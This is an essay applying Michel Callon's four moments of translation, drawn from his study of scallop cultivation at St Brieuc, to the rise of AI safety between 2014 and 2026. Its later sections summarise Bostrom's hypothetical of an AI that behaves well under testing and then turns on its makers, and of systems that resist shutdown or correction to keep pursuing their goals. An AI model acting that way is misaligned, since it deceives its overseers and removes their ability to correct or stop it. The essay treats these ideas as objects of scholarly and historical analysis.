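# Callon's four moments of translation and the growth of AI safety, 2014 to 2026

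## Callon's study of the scallops and its four moments

The four moments of translation are a sociological scheme for describing how a small group of people makes itself indispensable to others and comes to speak for them. The French sociologist Michel Callon (1945–2025) based the scheme on a single case, in which three marine biologists tried to cultivate scallops in St Brieuc Bay, on the north coast of Brittany, in the 1970s. In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) called the moments problematization, interessement, enrolment and mobilization. He called the whole process translation, meaning that one actor redefines what others are and what they want so that it can act through them and speak for them. The study became a founding text of actor-network theory, the school of Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law, which follows the ties between people, institutions and things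 without deciding in advance which of them matter.

AI safety is the research field and movement concerned with severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Much of its technical work goes into alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for a wider conception that includes any effort to prevent or mitigate harm from AI systems, and treats work on bias, misinformation or privacy as continuous with the topics the field has considered central. The narrower usage suits a comparison with Callon better because it identifies a group with a programme to promote. In 2014 that group was a few philosophers and donors. By 2026 machine learning researchers (who build programs that learn from data), AI companies and governments were all involved to some degree. Callon wanted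 to know how this kind of involvement came about in a fishing community, and how sincere it was.

### A falling stock and a report from Japan

Callon's story starts at a conference in Brest in 1972, where scientists and fishermen's representatives discussed whether cultivation could raise scallop production. Three researchers from CNEXO, a French public body for the study and exploitation of the oceans, had returned from Japan with news of a method that worked there. Japanese growers hung collectors in the sea, where scallop larvae attached themselves and grew out of reach of predators. The growers then scattered the young shells on the sea bed and harvested them two or three years later. *Résultats préliminaires de l'expérience de collecte de naissain de coquille Saint-Jacques*, by Buestel, Dao and Muller-Feuga, shows why the method appealed, with figures for Mutsu Bay rising from 430 tonnes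 in 1963 to 6,000 in 1969 and about 40,000 in 1972. This is the biologists' own paper on the first French trial, and several points in Callon's account can be checked against it. It credits Muller-Feuga and another colleague, J. Querellou, with bringing the idea home, so Callon slightly simplifies the story by referring to three travellers.

In the roadstead of Brest, starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging had nearly destroyed the scallop fishery. In the discussion that followed the paper, Dao said it had declined from 3,000 tonnes a year in 1950–52 to 1,700–1,800 from 1956 and 200 from 1963. The fishery at St Brieuc was declining more slowly, partly because buyers prefer scallops that carry their coral (the bright roe). St Brieuc scallops lose their coral in spring and summer, so the fishermen stayed ashore for half the year and the stock had time to breed. Even so, the fishermen's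 representatives had begun to worry about falling production.

Few people knew much about young scallops. Callon writes that biologists had taken little interest in the animal and that fishermen had only seen it full-grown, in the dredge. Buestel and colleagues joked that the French had good knowledge of only one phase of its life, the "gustatory" one.

### Problematization

On their return, the three researchers wrote reports and articles. In Callon's reading, they used these to ask whether the Japanese experience would carry over to St Brieuc, where the species is different (*Pecten maximus*, where the Japanese grow *Patinopecten yessoensis*), and to define who else had a stake in the answer and what that stake was. Callon calls this problematization, which means defining a problem, the parties to it and their interests so that all the parties need the definer's programme.

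The researchers defined three other parties. The fishermen were taking every last scallop and would ruin themselves if they continued, but they understood their long-term economic interests well enough to want the bay restocked. Scientific colleagues knew nothing about how scallops attach themselves and would want to know. The researchers had to suppose that the scallops could anchor to a support and that, once sheltered there, they would survive and multiply. They described themselves as "basic" scientists who wanted to add to knowledge and, by doing so, make the fishermen's lives easier. Callon remarks that these definitions are rough. In their reports, the researchers treated the fishermen as interchangeable and did not say whether they formed a united group.

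One question, whether *Pecten maximus* anchors, held the parties together. Callon calls this an obligatory passage point, a question or programme that every party must go through to get what it wants, according to whoever defines it. For the scallops to survive, the colleagues to advance their knowledge and the fishermen to keep their living, all of them need to know how scallops anchor and to recognize that an alliance around that question can benefit them. None can succeed alone, because predators threaten the scallops, greed for this year's catch threatens the fishermen, and the colleagues lack observations of the animal in the sea.

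The question was less open than this makes it sound. Before any collector went into the water, Buestel had raised a small batch of larvae and found that the young attach themselves when they are about a quarter of a millimetre long. In March 1973 the team picked through tonnes of sediment dredged from St Brieuc Bay and recovered some fifty young scallops, a few of them still attached by a byssus, the tuft of threads many shellfish use to fasten themselves. Nobody knew whether enough larvae would settle on man-made supports to restock a bay. Callon lists this among the researchers' questions, but he lets the simpler question of whether scallops attach stand for all of them, and perhaps the researchers did too. A passage point has to be short enough for people with very different concerns to repeat, so it usually leaves something out.

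### Interessement

The alliance was still only proposed at this point, and each party could refuse its assigned role because it already had ties to others who would define it differently. In interessement, the second moment, an actor places devices between a party and these rivals. Callon traces the word to the Latin *inter-esse*, to be in between, and illustrates it with a triangle in which A interests B by cutting or weakening B's links with C (and with any D or E). A's methods range from force to a simple request, depending on how firm those links are and how closely B's view already matches A's.

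His model case is the collector, a small-meshed bag containing material for larvae to settle on. The researchers hung collectors from towlines moored in the bay. Water and larvae can enter through the mesh, but the larvae cannot leave once their shells have grown. In the triangle, the researchers are A and the larvae are B. C is the starfish that eat the larvae, the currents that carry them off and the dredge that crushes them. The bag stands physically between B and all of these. Callon adds that the bag also embodies the researchers' beliefs. It makes sense only if larvae are defenceless, if they anchor, and if the St Brieuc scallops resemble Japanese scallops closely enough, so an empty bag counts against the whole problematization.

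Buestel and colleagues adapted the gear. They mounted the anchors on chains because the tide in Brittany rises and falls by four to seven metres, compared with one metre in Japan. They filled the bags with nylon thread, straw, horsehair or broom to see which the larvae settled on. They set out three identical lines of ten collectors each, and every fifteen days they hauled one in and replaced it with a fresh line. By comparing successive lines, they could work out when the larvae had settled and how fast they grew.

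The researchers used talk and writing to interest the human parties. They met with the fishermen's professional organizations, showed curves of the collapsing stock and described the spectacular Japanese results. They told colleagues, at conferences and in articles, that the literature contained nothing on a species of growing economic importance. Callon says more elaborate devices were unnecessary because neither group needed much persuading.

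That judgement is open to question, because the collectors separated the larvae from their rivals, but the meetings did not do the same for the fishermen. The rival for a fisherman's attention was the next catch, and Callon notes at the start of his account that scallop prices are spectacularly high around Christmas and that sales rise regardless. The curves and the talks did not change that market. Callon does not draw the connection, but it seems to fit his triangle, with the researchers as A, the fishermen as B, and the next catch as C, the rival that was still in place.

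### Enrolment

Enrolment, the third moment, occurs when a party accepts the role that another has offered it, which may not happen even if the device is well made. Callon describes it as the bargaining, tricks and trials of strength that accompany interessement and let it succeed. In the bay, it meant turning a question into statements that people could rely on, namely that *Pecten maximus* anchors and that the fishermen want to restock.

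Callon says, in a deliberately odd phrase, that the longest negotiations were with the scallops. Four of the six towlines in the bay began well, though their later results varied. Larvae settled more readily in the inner part of the bay, where tidal currents are weaker, and especially within five metres of the sea floor. Young scallops grew more slowly on straw, broom and horsehair, which packed down and kept the water from circulating. Callon treats each of these findings as a concession by the researchers, who move their gear until the larvae settle.

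One item on Callon's list of hostile forces looks like a mistranslation. In the English text, the researchers complain that "parasites are attracted" and that many visitors displaced lines and tangled collectors. The French paper has *levées "parasites"*, meaning stray haulings of the lines, and then mentions the same visitors. The natural reading is that people were pulling up gear that did not belong to them. If so, some of the resistance that Callon attributes to the sea came from people in boats, as early as the first summer of the experiment.

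By the time Buestel and colleagues reported, the collectors at Brest had usually caught no scallops, and sometimes one or two each. Those at St Brieuc had caught more than 500 in all. The researchers estimated that a well-placed collector could hold about 40, compared with 200 in the first Japanese year and 10,000 five years later. They admitted that their numbers were poor but argued that such numbers could not be accidental.

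The colleagues had to decide whether that sufficed. In Callon's account, they agreed to accept the count if the researchers acknowledged that others had been there before them. The printed discussion confirms that they made this demand. A biologist named Lucas called the paper a landmark in the cultivation of *Pecten maximus*, but insisted that others had already published the fact of attachment by a byssus. Lubet agreed with him about the biology, and described the young scallops of a related species that his own cages in the bay of Toulon had been catching for years. Marteil said that attachment was known and that the new finding was how long it lasted. Dao answered that, in his experience, people start talking once somebody has done the work. Callon writes that the researchers accepted the terms with irony. The irony is clear in the printed discussion, but the acceptance is harder to find.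 In any case, both sides conceded something, since the colleagues put their authority behind a thin result and the researchers had to share credit for the discovery.

There was no bargain with the fishermen's delegates. Callon describes them as watching "like amused spectators", ready to accept whatever the specialists concluded. He calls this consent without discussion. The fishermen's side takes up three words of the printed discussion. When somebody asked whether the stock at Brest was holding up, Dao said he would prefer a representative of the fishermen to reply, and a man named Didou said "Il se maintient" (it is holding). Dao then pointed out that it was holding at a very low level.

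Callon describes several ways of bringing actors into a role: physical violence (which the researchers used against predators), seduction, transaction, and consent without discussion. He does not compare their strength, but the later history of the bay suggests that they differ.

### Mobilization

The researchers had so far dealt with only a few larvae, delegates and colleagues, but they needed whole populations. Mobilization, the fourth moment, is when a few spokespersons stand for those populations and the populations do not disown them. A spokesperson here is anyone or anything that people take to represent a larger group, from an elected delegate to a larva recorded in the results.

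Callon compares the counting of larvae to the counting of votes in detail. Counting the fishermen's ballots produces delegates, and counting the anchored larvae produces a statement about the species. The team shipped the collectors unopened to the laboratory at Brest and extracted and counted the larvae there in front of colleagues, much as scrutineers unseal a ballot box. Each step after that produces something easier to carry. The scallops become larvae, then numbers, then tables and curves that can be shown in a conference room. The fishermen become votes, then delegates, then an opinion on record. Both chains end with the same three researchers, who can say what the scallops do and what the fishermen want. Philosophers call the step from the counted larvae to the species induction, and political scientists call the step from voters to delegates representation. Callon claims that both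 steps raise the same difficulty, which is whether the rest of the scallops and fishermen will follow.

Callon places the high point in an amphitheatre of the Oceanographic Centre of Brest in November 1974, with about a hundred larvae representing the uncountable stock outside. The details do not quite agree with the biologists' paper. The discussion he quotes comes from a colloquium of October 1973, and the paper counts more than 500 young scallops at St Brieuc. Either there was a second meeting or he has the date wrong. His argument is the same with either number of scallops, since both are tiny compared with the population of a bay.

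Callon cautions against reading too much into this moment. "To speak for others is to first silence those in whose name we speak", he writes, and the silence is easily mistaken for agreement. He adds in a note that successful mobilization means only that the fishermen do not interrupt, not that all of them actively back their delegates.

### Dissidence

Callon uses "dissidence" for cases where those who are represented refuse to behave as their spokespersons said they would. The researchers had placed the young scallops from the first collectors on the floor of the bay, in an area protected by a concrete belt. Then, one Christmas Eve, a crowd of fishermen went in and fished the reserve out. They made no statement and sent no delegation. Callon says they preferred the immediate catch to a hypothetical future reward.

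In Callon's account, the scallops had deserted too. The researchers put out their collectors again in the following years, but the collectors stayed empty. The researchers blamed water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease. Colleagues who had accepted the first result, the director of the laboratory and the organizations that funded the work all turned sceptical, and it was no longer clear that anchorage was an obligatory passage point. Callon's account ends with the researchers redesigning their gear and beginning a large campaign to educate the fishermen.

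Callon speaks of the "first (and only) anchorages", but the team's later papers describe further successes. Buestel, Dao and Lemarié (1979), in *Collecte de naissain de pectinidés en Bretagne*, reported that collectors in St Brieuc Bay gathered up to 370 young scallops each in 1975, far more than in 1973. *Aquaculture extensive de la coquille Saint-Jacques*, by Buestel and Dao (June 1979), reported well over 200 per collector in 1975 and 1976, but far fewer than 200 in 1974, 1977 and 1978. Buestel and Dao had also worked with the local fisheries committees to sow 26,000 young scallops from the 1976 season in the roadstead of Brest. Some fifteen months later, divers found about half of them alive.

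There were years of empty bags, but also two good years that Callon leaves out. Buestel and Dao attributed the bad years to the weather and, above all, to a shortage of breeding adults. On that explanation, the larvae still anchored, but there were fewer of them. The first count had correctly shown that the species anchors, but it was a poor guide to how many young anybody could collect in a given summer. Callon uses "dissidence" without separating the two, which may be reasonable for his purposes, since the researchers had promised a restocked bay and could not deliver it. But a sample that misleads about what a population does fails differently from one that misleads about how often it does it, and Callon's scheme has only one word for both.

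The Christmas Eve raid is the clearer case because the fishermen could undoubtedly have left the reserve alone. It was a trial of strength, meaning an event that shows whether actors keep an accepted role when doing so requires a sacrifice. The fishermen's delegates had accepted the role when it required none, and the fishermen did not keep it.

Although the translation failed on its own terms, the fishery and the research continued, and the people involved did rather well. Callon says in a note that by 1984 the fishermen of St Brieuc were earning about £25,000 a year after expenses, for five hours' work a week over six months, and he credits the alliances he has described. Over ten years, he says, the fishermen had become a group with privileges to defend, and a community of scallop specialists had grown up around them. Dao, Buestel and colleagues later described a programme that ran from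 1983 to 1987 and aimed to demonstrate restocking at Brest and bring new management methods to St Brieuc. They said the results made it possible to stabilize the annual production of St Brieuc Bay, though the human context of the fisheries still prevented them from applying everything they had worked out. The restocking at Brest relied on hatcheries for its young scallops, which avoided the question that had started the original research.

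### Three principles and a warning

Callon wrote the essay to show that a sociologist could work under three rules, and its vocabulary makes little sense without them. One of them, agnosticism, requires the observer to take no side in the scientific dispute or on what the actors say about society. When a biologist offers a theory of what fishermen want, the sociologist records it and does not correct it with a theory about class or institutions. Callon argues that sociologists disagree among themselves at least as much as biologists do, so "society" cannot be a settled basis for explaining a dispute about nature.

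Under the second rule, generalized symmetry, the observer must use the same vocabulary to describe people, institutions and natural or technical things. Callon took the idea from David Bloor, who had asked sociologists to explain both sides of a scientific controversy in the same terms, and extended it from opinions to everything that figures in the controversy. This is why he writes that the larvae "vote". When he says that a scallop accepts or refuses, he makes no claim about its motives, and the reasons for what it does may lie in its genes or anywhere else. He considers only how the other parties define its conduct and whether the conduct fits that definition. Under the third rule, free association, the observer must not sort events into natural and social beforehand. Callon thinks that keeping to this rule let him follow a connection nobody would have predicted, between the anchoring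 of a larva and the future of a fishing community.

Critics of actor-network theory have never been comfortable with the idea that scallops negotiate, and Callon does not insist that they accept it. He says that a vocabulary of translation is no more or less valid than any other, and that the sociologist has to persuade colleagues that it was a good choice. The four moments are therefore a way to describe events, not predict them, and a good fit between the scheme and a new case is weak evidence of anything unless the fit could have failed.

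Callon warns that the four moments can overlap in reality and are never as distinct as his essay makes them. In the bay, the researchers were counting larvae as representatives while still coaxing those same larvae onto the collectors, and the talks meant to interest the delegates had already enrolled them. The moments are better understood as four aspects of one process than as successive stages.

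### Four questions to put to a case

Callon offers no test of whether a moment has succeeded. His narrative contains the materials for one, though, and a question for each moment can be drawn from it:

1. Problematization: did others accept that they needed the programme?
2. Interessement: did a device displace the rivals?
3. Enrolment: did a party accept a role at some cost to itself?
4. Mobilization: did those whom the spokespersons represented follow them?

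The third departs furthest from the text, since Callon counts consent without discussion as enrolment like any other. The reason for requiring a sacrifice is what happened afterwards. A delegate who agrees to everything in advance may be convinced, polite or not listening, and an observer can't tell which until keeping the agreement requires giving something up. Looking for a sacrifice is a rough way to tell them apart early. It can fail, because the colleagues, who did strike a bargain, also lost faith when the collectors came up empty. But they doubted because of evidence that bore on what they had agreed to, while the fishermen went out on Christmas Eve without waiting for any.

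The questions give a mixed result when applied to the bay. The colleagues and the delegates both accepted that the programme was needed, at least at first. The collectors kept the starfish off the larvae, but nothing kept the fishermen away from the Christmas market. The colleagues and the researchers each gave something up, while the delegates gave up nothing. The fishermen did not follow their delegates, and the scallops "followed" in some years but not in others. A single case cannot show that consent always breaks down when it requires little of those who give it, but it does show what to look at. The results for the fishermen were poor on the second, third and fourth questions and good only on the first, which required only their agreement.

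### Provisional roles in AI safety

Nobody appears to have published a study of AI safety in four moments, although several works come close. *The Robots Are Here*, a chapter in a book on actor-network theory, uses the four moments as its model to argue that technology is becoming the central actor, and suggests that the scheme may not suffice for translations led by a future "Super AI". *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) uses actor-network theory to discuss AI agents that interact with one another. The nearest work on AI safety as a community is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which traces how overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement for doing good by calculation), longtermism (a concern for the far future) and existential risk (the danger of human extinction or something comparable) merged into a single "epistemic community". According to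 Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed told a meeting that this community has its own terminology, source texts and knowledge claims. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* treats the term "AI safety" as a boundary object, something loose enough for different communities to share without agreeing on a definition. Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, examines the social groups that shape the meanings of "AI" and "existential risk". These works mostly examine how a community holds together or how a term functions, whereas Callon's scheme directs attention to the people outside the community and what each of them agreed to.

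It can do that only after someone has assigned the roles, which is a matter of interpretation. The assignment below is one of several that a reasonable person might propose.

Early advocates and funders take the place of the three researchers. They had the programme, and they told everyone else why they needed it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over a decade rich donors from the technology industry put hundreds of millions of dollars into persuading leading institutions, through grants and nonprofits, that existential risk from AI deserved their attention. The money also produced a stream of recruits for AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy alone directed $336 million to AI safety research, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). The parallel is a little loose here. The biologists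 of Brest had to keep a laboratory director and outside sponsors happy, and the sponsors wavered when the collectors came up empty. In AI safety, some of the people who defined the problem also controlled the funding.

Machine learning researchers correspond to the scientific colleagues in Callon's study. They are the ones who can judge whether a result counts, and like Lucas and Lubet, they may want credit for their own earlier work. AI companies correspond to the fishermen. They make their living from AI and compete over it today, and an advocate can plausibly tell them that restraint serves their long-term interest. They also act through delegates, who sign statements and publish safety frameworks (policies that tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous model capabilities). One can ask whether a company does what its delegates said, just as one can ask whether a port's boats do. The comparison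 has an obvious weak point, since AI companies build the systems they profit from and fishermen do not make scallops.

AI systems correspond to the scallops. Developers and outside testers observe a system in a limited number of trials, turn its behaviour into scores, and give the scores to the people who decide whether to release it. The behaviour in the trials stands for behaviour in use, much as the anchored larvae stood for the scallops of the bay. Callon's second rule lets us ask whether behaviour in use will match the trials without supposing that an AI system wants anything, just as he asks whether other larvae will anchor. The biologists' later figures suggest asking separately whether a test shows what a system can do and whether it shows how often the system will do it.

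Governments have no clear counterpart in Callon's study. The French state was present at St Brieuc. It ran the public body that employed the researchers, and its rules, as Buestel and colleagues mention in passing, amounted to a ban on fishing scallops under two years old. Callon gives it no role because he follows the actors named in the researchers' problematization, and the state was not among them. AI safety advocates did name governments, which have at different times looked like colleagues in need of convincing, like sponsors, and like an authority able to bind the fishermen. Governments have also let advocates help write rules, a role no biologist has in Callon's account. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) records that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom it describes as an influential spokesperson for AI safety, became chair in October 2024 of one of the working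 groups on the European Commission's Code of Practice for AI.

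## Problematization: how the danger was defined, 2014 to 2016

The advocates who stand in for Callon's researchers defined their problem twice. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about machines more capable than people. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organization founded the year before, published an open letter about AI research. Bostrom signed the letter, and one of its drafters worked at his institute, but the book and the letter give AI researchers, companies and governments quite different reasons to care.

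### A machine with almost any goal

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compares humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. Humanity's fate would likewise depend on a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. People's one advantage is that they make the first move. Reason's review, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, quotes Bostrom calling this "the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced".

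*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, separates the claims that support Bostrom's conclusion. One is that a superintelligence could take control of any resource on earth, including people. Another, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's abilities do little to determine its final goals, so a brilliant machine could have a trivial aim. The instrumental convergence thesis adds that very different goals tend to require the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. If machines become superintelligent by rapidly improving themselves, which Bostrom considers a serious possibility, these claims together make the extinction of human civilization a "plausible default outcome".

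In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), an interview with his publisher, Oxford University Press, Bostrom describes a machine that has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and the ability to achieve it. The machine would have a reason to eliminate people, because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain atoms that it could turn into paperclips. It would need no malice to do this, and Bostrom thinks most possible goals would have similar results.

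Developers would therefore have to find a goal that is truly good for people and build it into the first superintelligence from the start, because a system with the wrong goal would foresee their attempts to correct it and take precautions. Bostrom calls this the control problem and said in the interview that nobody yet knew how to solve it. A commentary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) presents it as a principal-agent problem, in which one party depends on another to act on its behalf, though their interests may differ. One group of remedies in the book limits what the system can do.

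Testing would not settle the matter either. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes a scenario in which driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they become smarter, so everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sealed environment. It behaves well, they release it, and it turns on them. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, since a weak system with bad goals may have good reason to cooperate until it is strong. It is as if the larvae in the scallop study anchored because they were going to be counted.

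The story portrays the other parties unflatteringly, though not as villains. In the story, large industries have a vested interest in the technology, and many people regard it as essential to national competitiveness and military security. Scientists have built careers on it and spent most of a century getting this far. None of them will stop just as the work is about to succeed. Bostrom, speaking for himself in the interview, said much the same. He called the question of whether to stop building AI "somewhat idle" because the incentives are strong and the contributing fields are spread across the world.

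He therefore needed people to solve a problem that their current work gave them little reason to take up. According to *Superintelligence 29*, the last instalment of an online reading group's guide to the book, his final chapter recommends technical work on safety, promoting "best practices" among AI researchers, and building a base of supporters who take the future seriously, including a well-informed network of donors. The previous instalment, *Superintelligence 28*, summarizes his "common good principle", that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. He thought it best to propose collaboration early, while nobody knew who would gain most from it, but saw that few people would consider the project important so early.

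### Puerto Rico

From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on the future of AI. About 80 people came, according to the institute's review of its year (Conn 2015). They included AI researchers from universities and companies, as well as economists, lawyers and philosophers. The institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn helped pay for it.

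According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organizers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission. The scientific organizing committee included all three founders of DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google had bought, along with Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. People from the companies that the advocates most needed to interest had therefore helped plan the meeting. The programme lists no speaker or panellist with a government affiliation.

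One of the five three-hour sessions, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", covered Bostrom's subject. He spoke in it alongside Tallinn, the computer scientist Bart Selman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who pledged money for research grants at the end of the conference. Other sessions covered employment, the law, and how and when human-level AI might arrive. The organizers asked participants in the session on human-level AI to leave questions about machine goals and ethics until Bostrom's session that afternoon. A sceptic could therefore spend most of the conference on topics that did not require a view about extinction.

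The letter came out of this meeting. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, reports that the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's institute wrote the first drafts of the letter and the attached research priorities document. They then took comments from people they hoped to persuade, including Horvitz, Selman and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Callon mentions no similar consultation at St Brieuc.

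Conn writes that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference and that "essentially everyone" had signed the open letter by the end. This is the organizers' account, and nobody appears to have published a list of those who declined. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories on 11 January. The Future of Humanity Institute later reported more than 5,000. The letter's own page now shows 11,251, although it also gives the figure as "over 8,000".

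The early signatories matter more than the total number of signatures. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three leading figures in machine learning, as well as the founders of DeepMind, the president of the main association of AI researchers (AAAI) and the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia.

### "Robust and beneficial"

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is four paragraphs long, and most of it recounts the progress of AI. The signatories recommend more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", and explain this phrase by adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They refer to what might go wrong only as "potential pitfalls", and do not use the words "risk", "superintelligence" or "extinction".

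The attached document is more specific. In the published version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, begin with short-term topics such as unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. They then divide the technical work into four parts:

- Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?").
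- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted effects ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating it.
- Control means keeping meaningful human authority over it once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" uses a textbook example to show how validity can fail. A robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. The paperclip problem involves the same kind of mistake, but an engineer can accept the household example without believing that anyone is in danger.

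Bostrom's concerns appear near the end, in the control section of the long-term priorities. Russell and colleagues explain that a system choosing the best actions for a task has a reason to avoid being shut down or repurposed, and that many tasks also give it reasons to acquire resources. They recommend work on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist shutdown or repurposing. They also quote a 2008–09 AAAI panel that reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but thought more research would be valuable. Horvitz and Selman chaired that panel, and both signed the letter.

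The table compares the roles each text gives the four parties. Neither text sets out the roles in this form, so the entries are an interpretation.

| Party | Bostrom | The letter and Russell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Want to reach human-level AI; must solve the control problem first | Want AI to benefit society; must add research on robustness and benefits |
| Companies | Want to profit from more capable systems; must not treat good test results as proof of safety | Want valuable products and legal certainty; need systems that behave as intended |
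| Governments | Want economic and military advantage; must collaborate for the common good | Want the benefits of AI with few harms; need expert advice and research on policy |
| AI systems | Pursue almost any goal, so they seek resources and resist correction; must have a good goal from the start | Pursue what designers specify, which may be wrong; must be verifiable, valid, secure and controllable |

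### What people could sign without agreeing

Bostrom and the letter differ most on the order of events. For Bostrom, control has to come before superintelligence, so a developer who has not solved it should not finish. The letter sets no such condition. Its signatories want research on making AI more capable and research on making it beneficial to proceed together, so a researcher could sign it and continue the same project without slowing down, giving anything up or changing subject.

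The wording also leaves open who "we" are in "what we want them to do". A company's customers, its shareholders and its government may want different things from the same system. Bostrom at least tries to answer this with his common good principle. Russell and colleagues raise related questions about inequality and public policy, but the letter itself does not mention companies or governments.

These omissions probably explain much of the letter's success. People who worried about jobs, wanted reliable robots or feared extinction could all find their concern in the attached document without endorsing the others'. The anchorage question at St Brieuc had equally broad appeal, but the biologists could look for the answer in their collector bags. The signatories of 2015 never said what result would show whether AI had become robust and beneficial.

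Press coverage did not always keep to the letter's mild wording. The Register (2015) reported the call for research but introduced the Future of Life Institute by its mission to reduce existential risks, and noted that Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the actor Morgan Freeman sat on its advisory board. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, observed that the argument had played out on blogs and in the popular press, where both sides were caricatured. Such coverage might well have embarrassed an AI researcher who had signed a sober call for research.

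### Mars and home insurance

The best-known objection came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, part of the Chinese search company. In an interview with the journalist Alexis Madrigal, which *Superintelligence 29* reproduces at length, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. He saw no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues were building to a dangerous machine, and he worried more about AI's effect on jobs.

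Ng added that thoughtful researchers, including Bengio and LeCun, had criticized the hype about "superintelligence", and he hoped this would end the argument. Bengio and LeCun had both signed the 2015 letter, but it does not mention superintelligence, so their signatures are poor evidence that the field had accepted Bostrom's problem. Bengio's signature was no guide to his later views either, since he became one of the best-known spokespersons for AI safety.

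Russell and colleagues disputed the claim that the danger was too remote. They pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. They argued that few people could be very confident that the chance of human-level AI was negligible, and that a modest chance justifies a modest investment, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires. The insurance comparison only partly meets Ng's objection, because homeowners know what their premiums buy, whereas Ng doubted that anyone could usefully work on the problem yet. Russell and colleagues' list of research topics is a better answer to that doubt.

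A reader of *Superintelligence 29* found another weakness in the Mars comparison. Overpopulation on Mars would be obvious long before it became critical, but the moment when work on AI safety becomes feasible might be hard to recognize and might come too late. The reader suggested that sceptics could name a point in advance, such as a particular test result, at which they would agree to start. This would have taken a researcher almost no effort at the time and given others a commitment to check later, but the letter contains no such commitment.

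Other objections concerned Bostrom's premises. Martin Tornberg, commenting on Bostrom's Oxford University Press interview, wrote that no superhuman intelligence would make paperclips its goal, because that is not an intelligent goal. This contradicts the orthogonality thesis, according to which intelligence is an ability to achieve goals and does not determine which goals are pursued. But the thesis shows only that a brilliant machine could have a terrible goal. To conclude that one probably would, Bostrom also needed the claim that good goals are rare and hard to specify. In 2014 he had arguments for that claim but no systems on which to test it.

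In comments included in *Superintelligence 28*, Miles Brundage noted that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on low "recalcitrance", meaning that a system would be easy to improve quickly. If improvement is slow, people have more time to notice and correct mistakes, which weakens the case for solving everything beforehand.

Ben Goertzel, who had also signed the letter and was trying to build general AI himself, was more concerned with what would follow if people accepted the argument. In Goertzel's (2015) summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wants heavy regulation of advanced AI development and perhaps its restriction to a small set of government-approved researchers. Bostrom seems milder in his interview, where he doubted that anyone could stop AI research. Goertzel had still seen that a passage point can keep people out, which an independent developer would have particular reason to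 worry about.

Some researchers called the new agenda "anti-AI". Russell and colleagues rejected the label "vigorously" and replied that AI researchers have a duty to ensure that their work benefits society.

### What AI safety covers now

Researchers still use both of these definitions. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini find no consensus on what belongs to the field and compare three conceptions of it. They favour the Safety Conception, which is the broad definition based on harm. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems, as Bostrom's argument would suggest. The Engineering Conception makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, which has established methods for identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood.

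They argue that many researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked but work with the catastrophic one in practice. Their examples include a Wikipedia article that defines the field by harm in general and then describes it as particularly concerned with existential risk. In a 2016 paper that helped set the early technical agenda, Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote of "unintended and harmful behavior" caused by poor design, a definition much closer to the letter's than to Bostrom's.

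None of the three conceptions quite fits the documents of 2015. The Engineering Conception would exclude the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, and with them the argument that started much of the field. Even the Safety Conception leaves out work on how AI could help people flourish, because that work isn't about harm. But Russell and colleagues included research on how automated societies might flourish. The text that received the most signatures was broader than any definition Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider.

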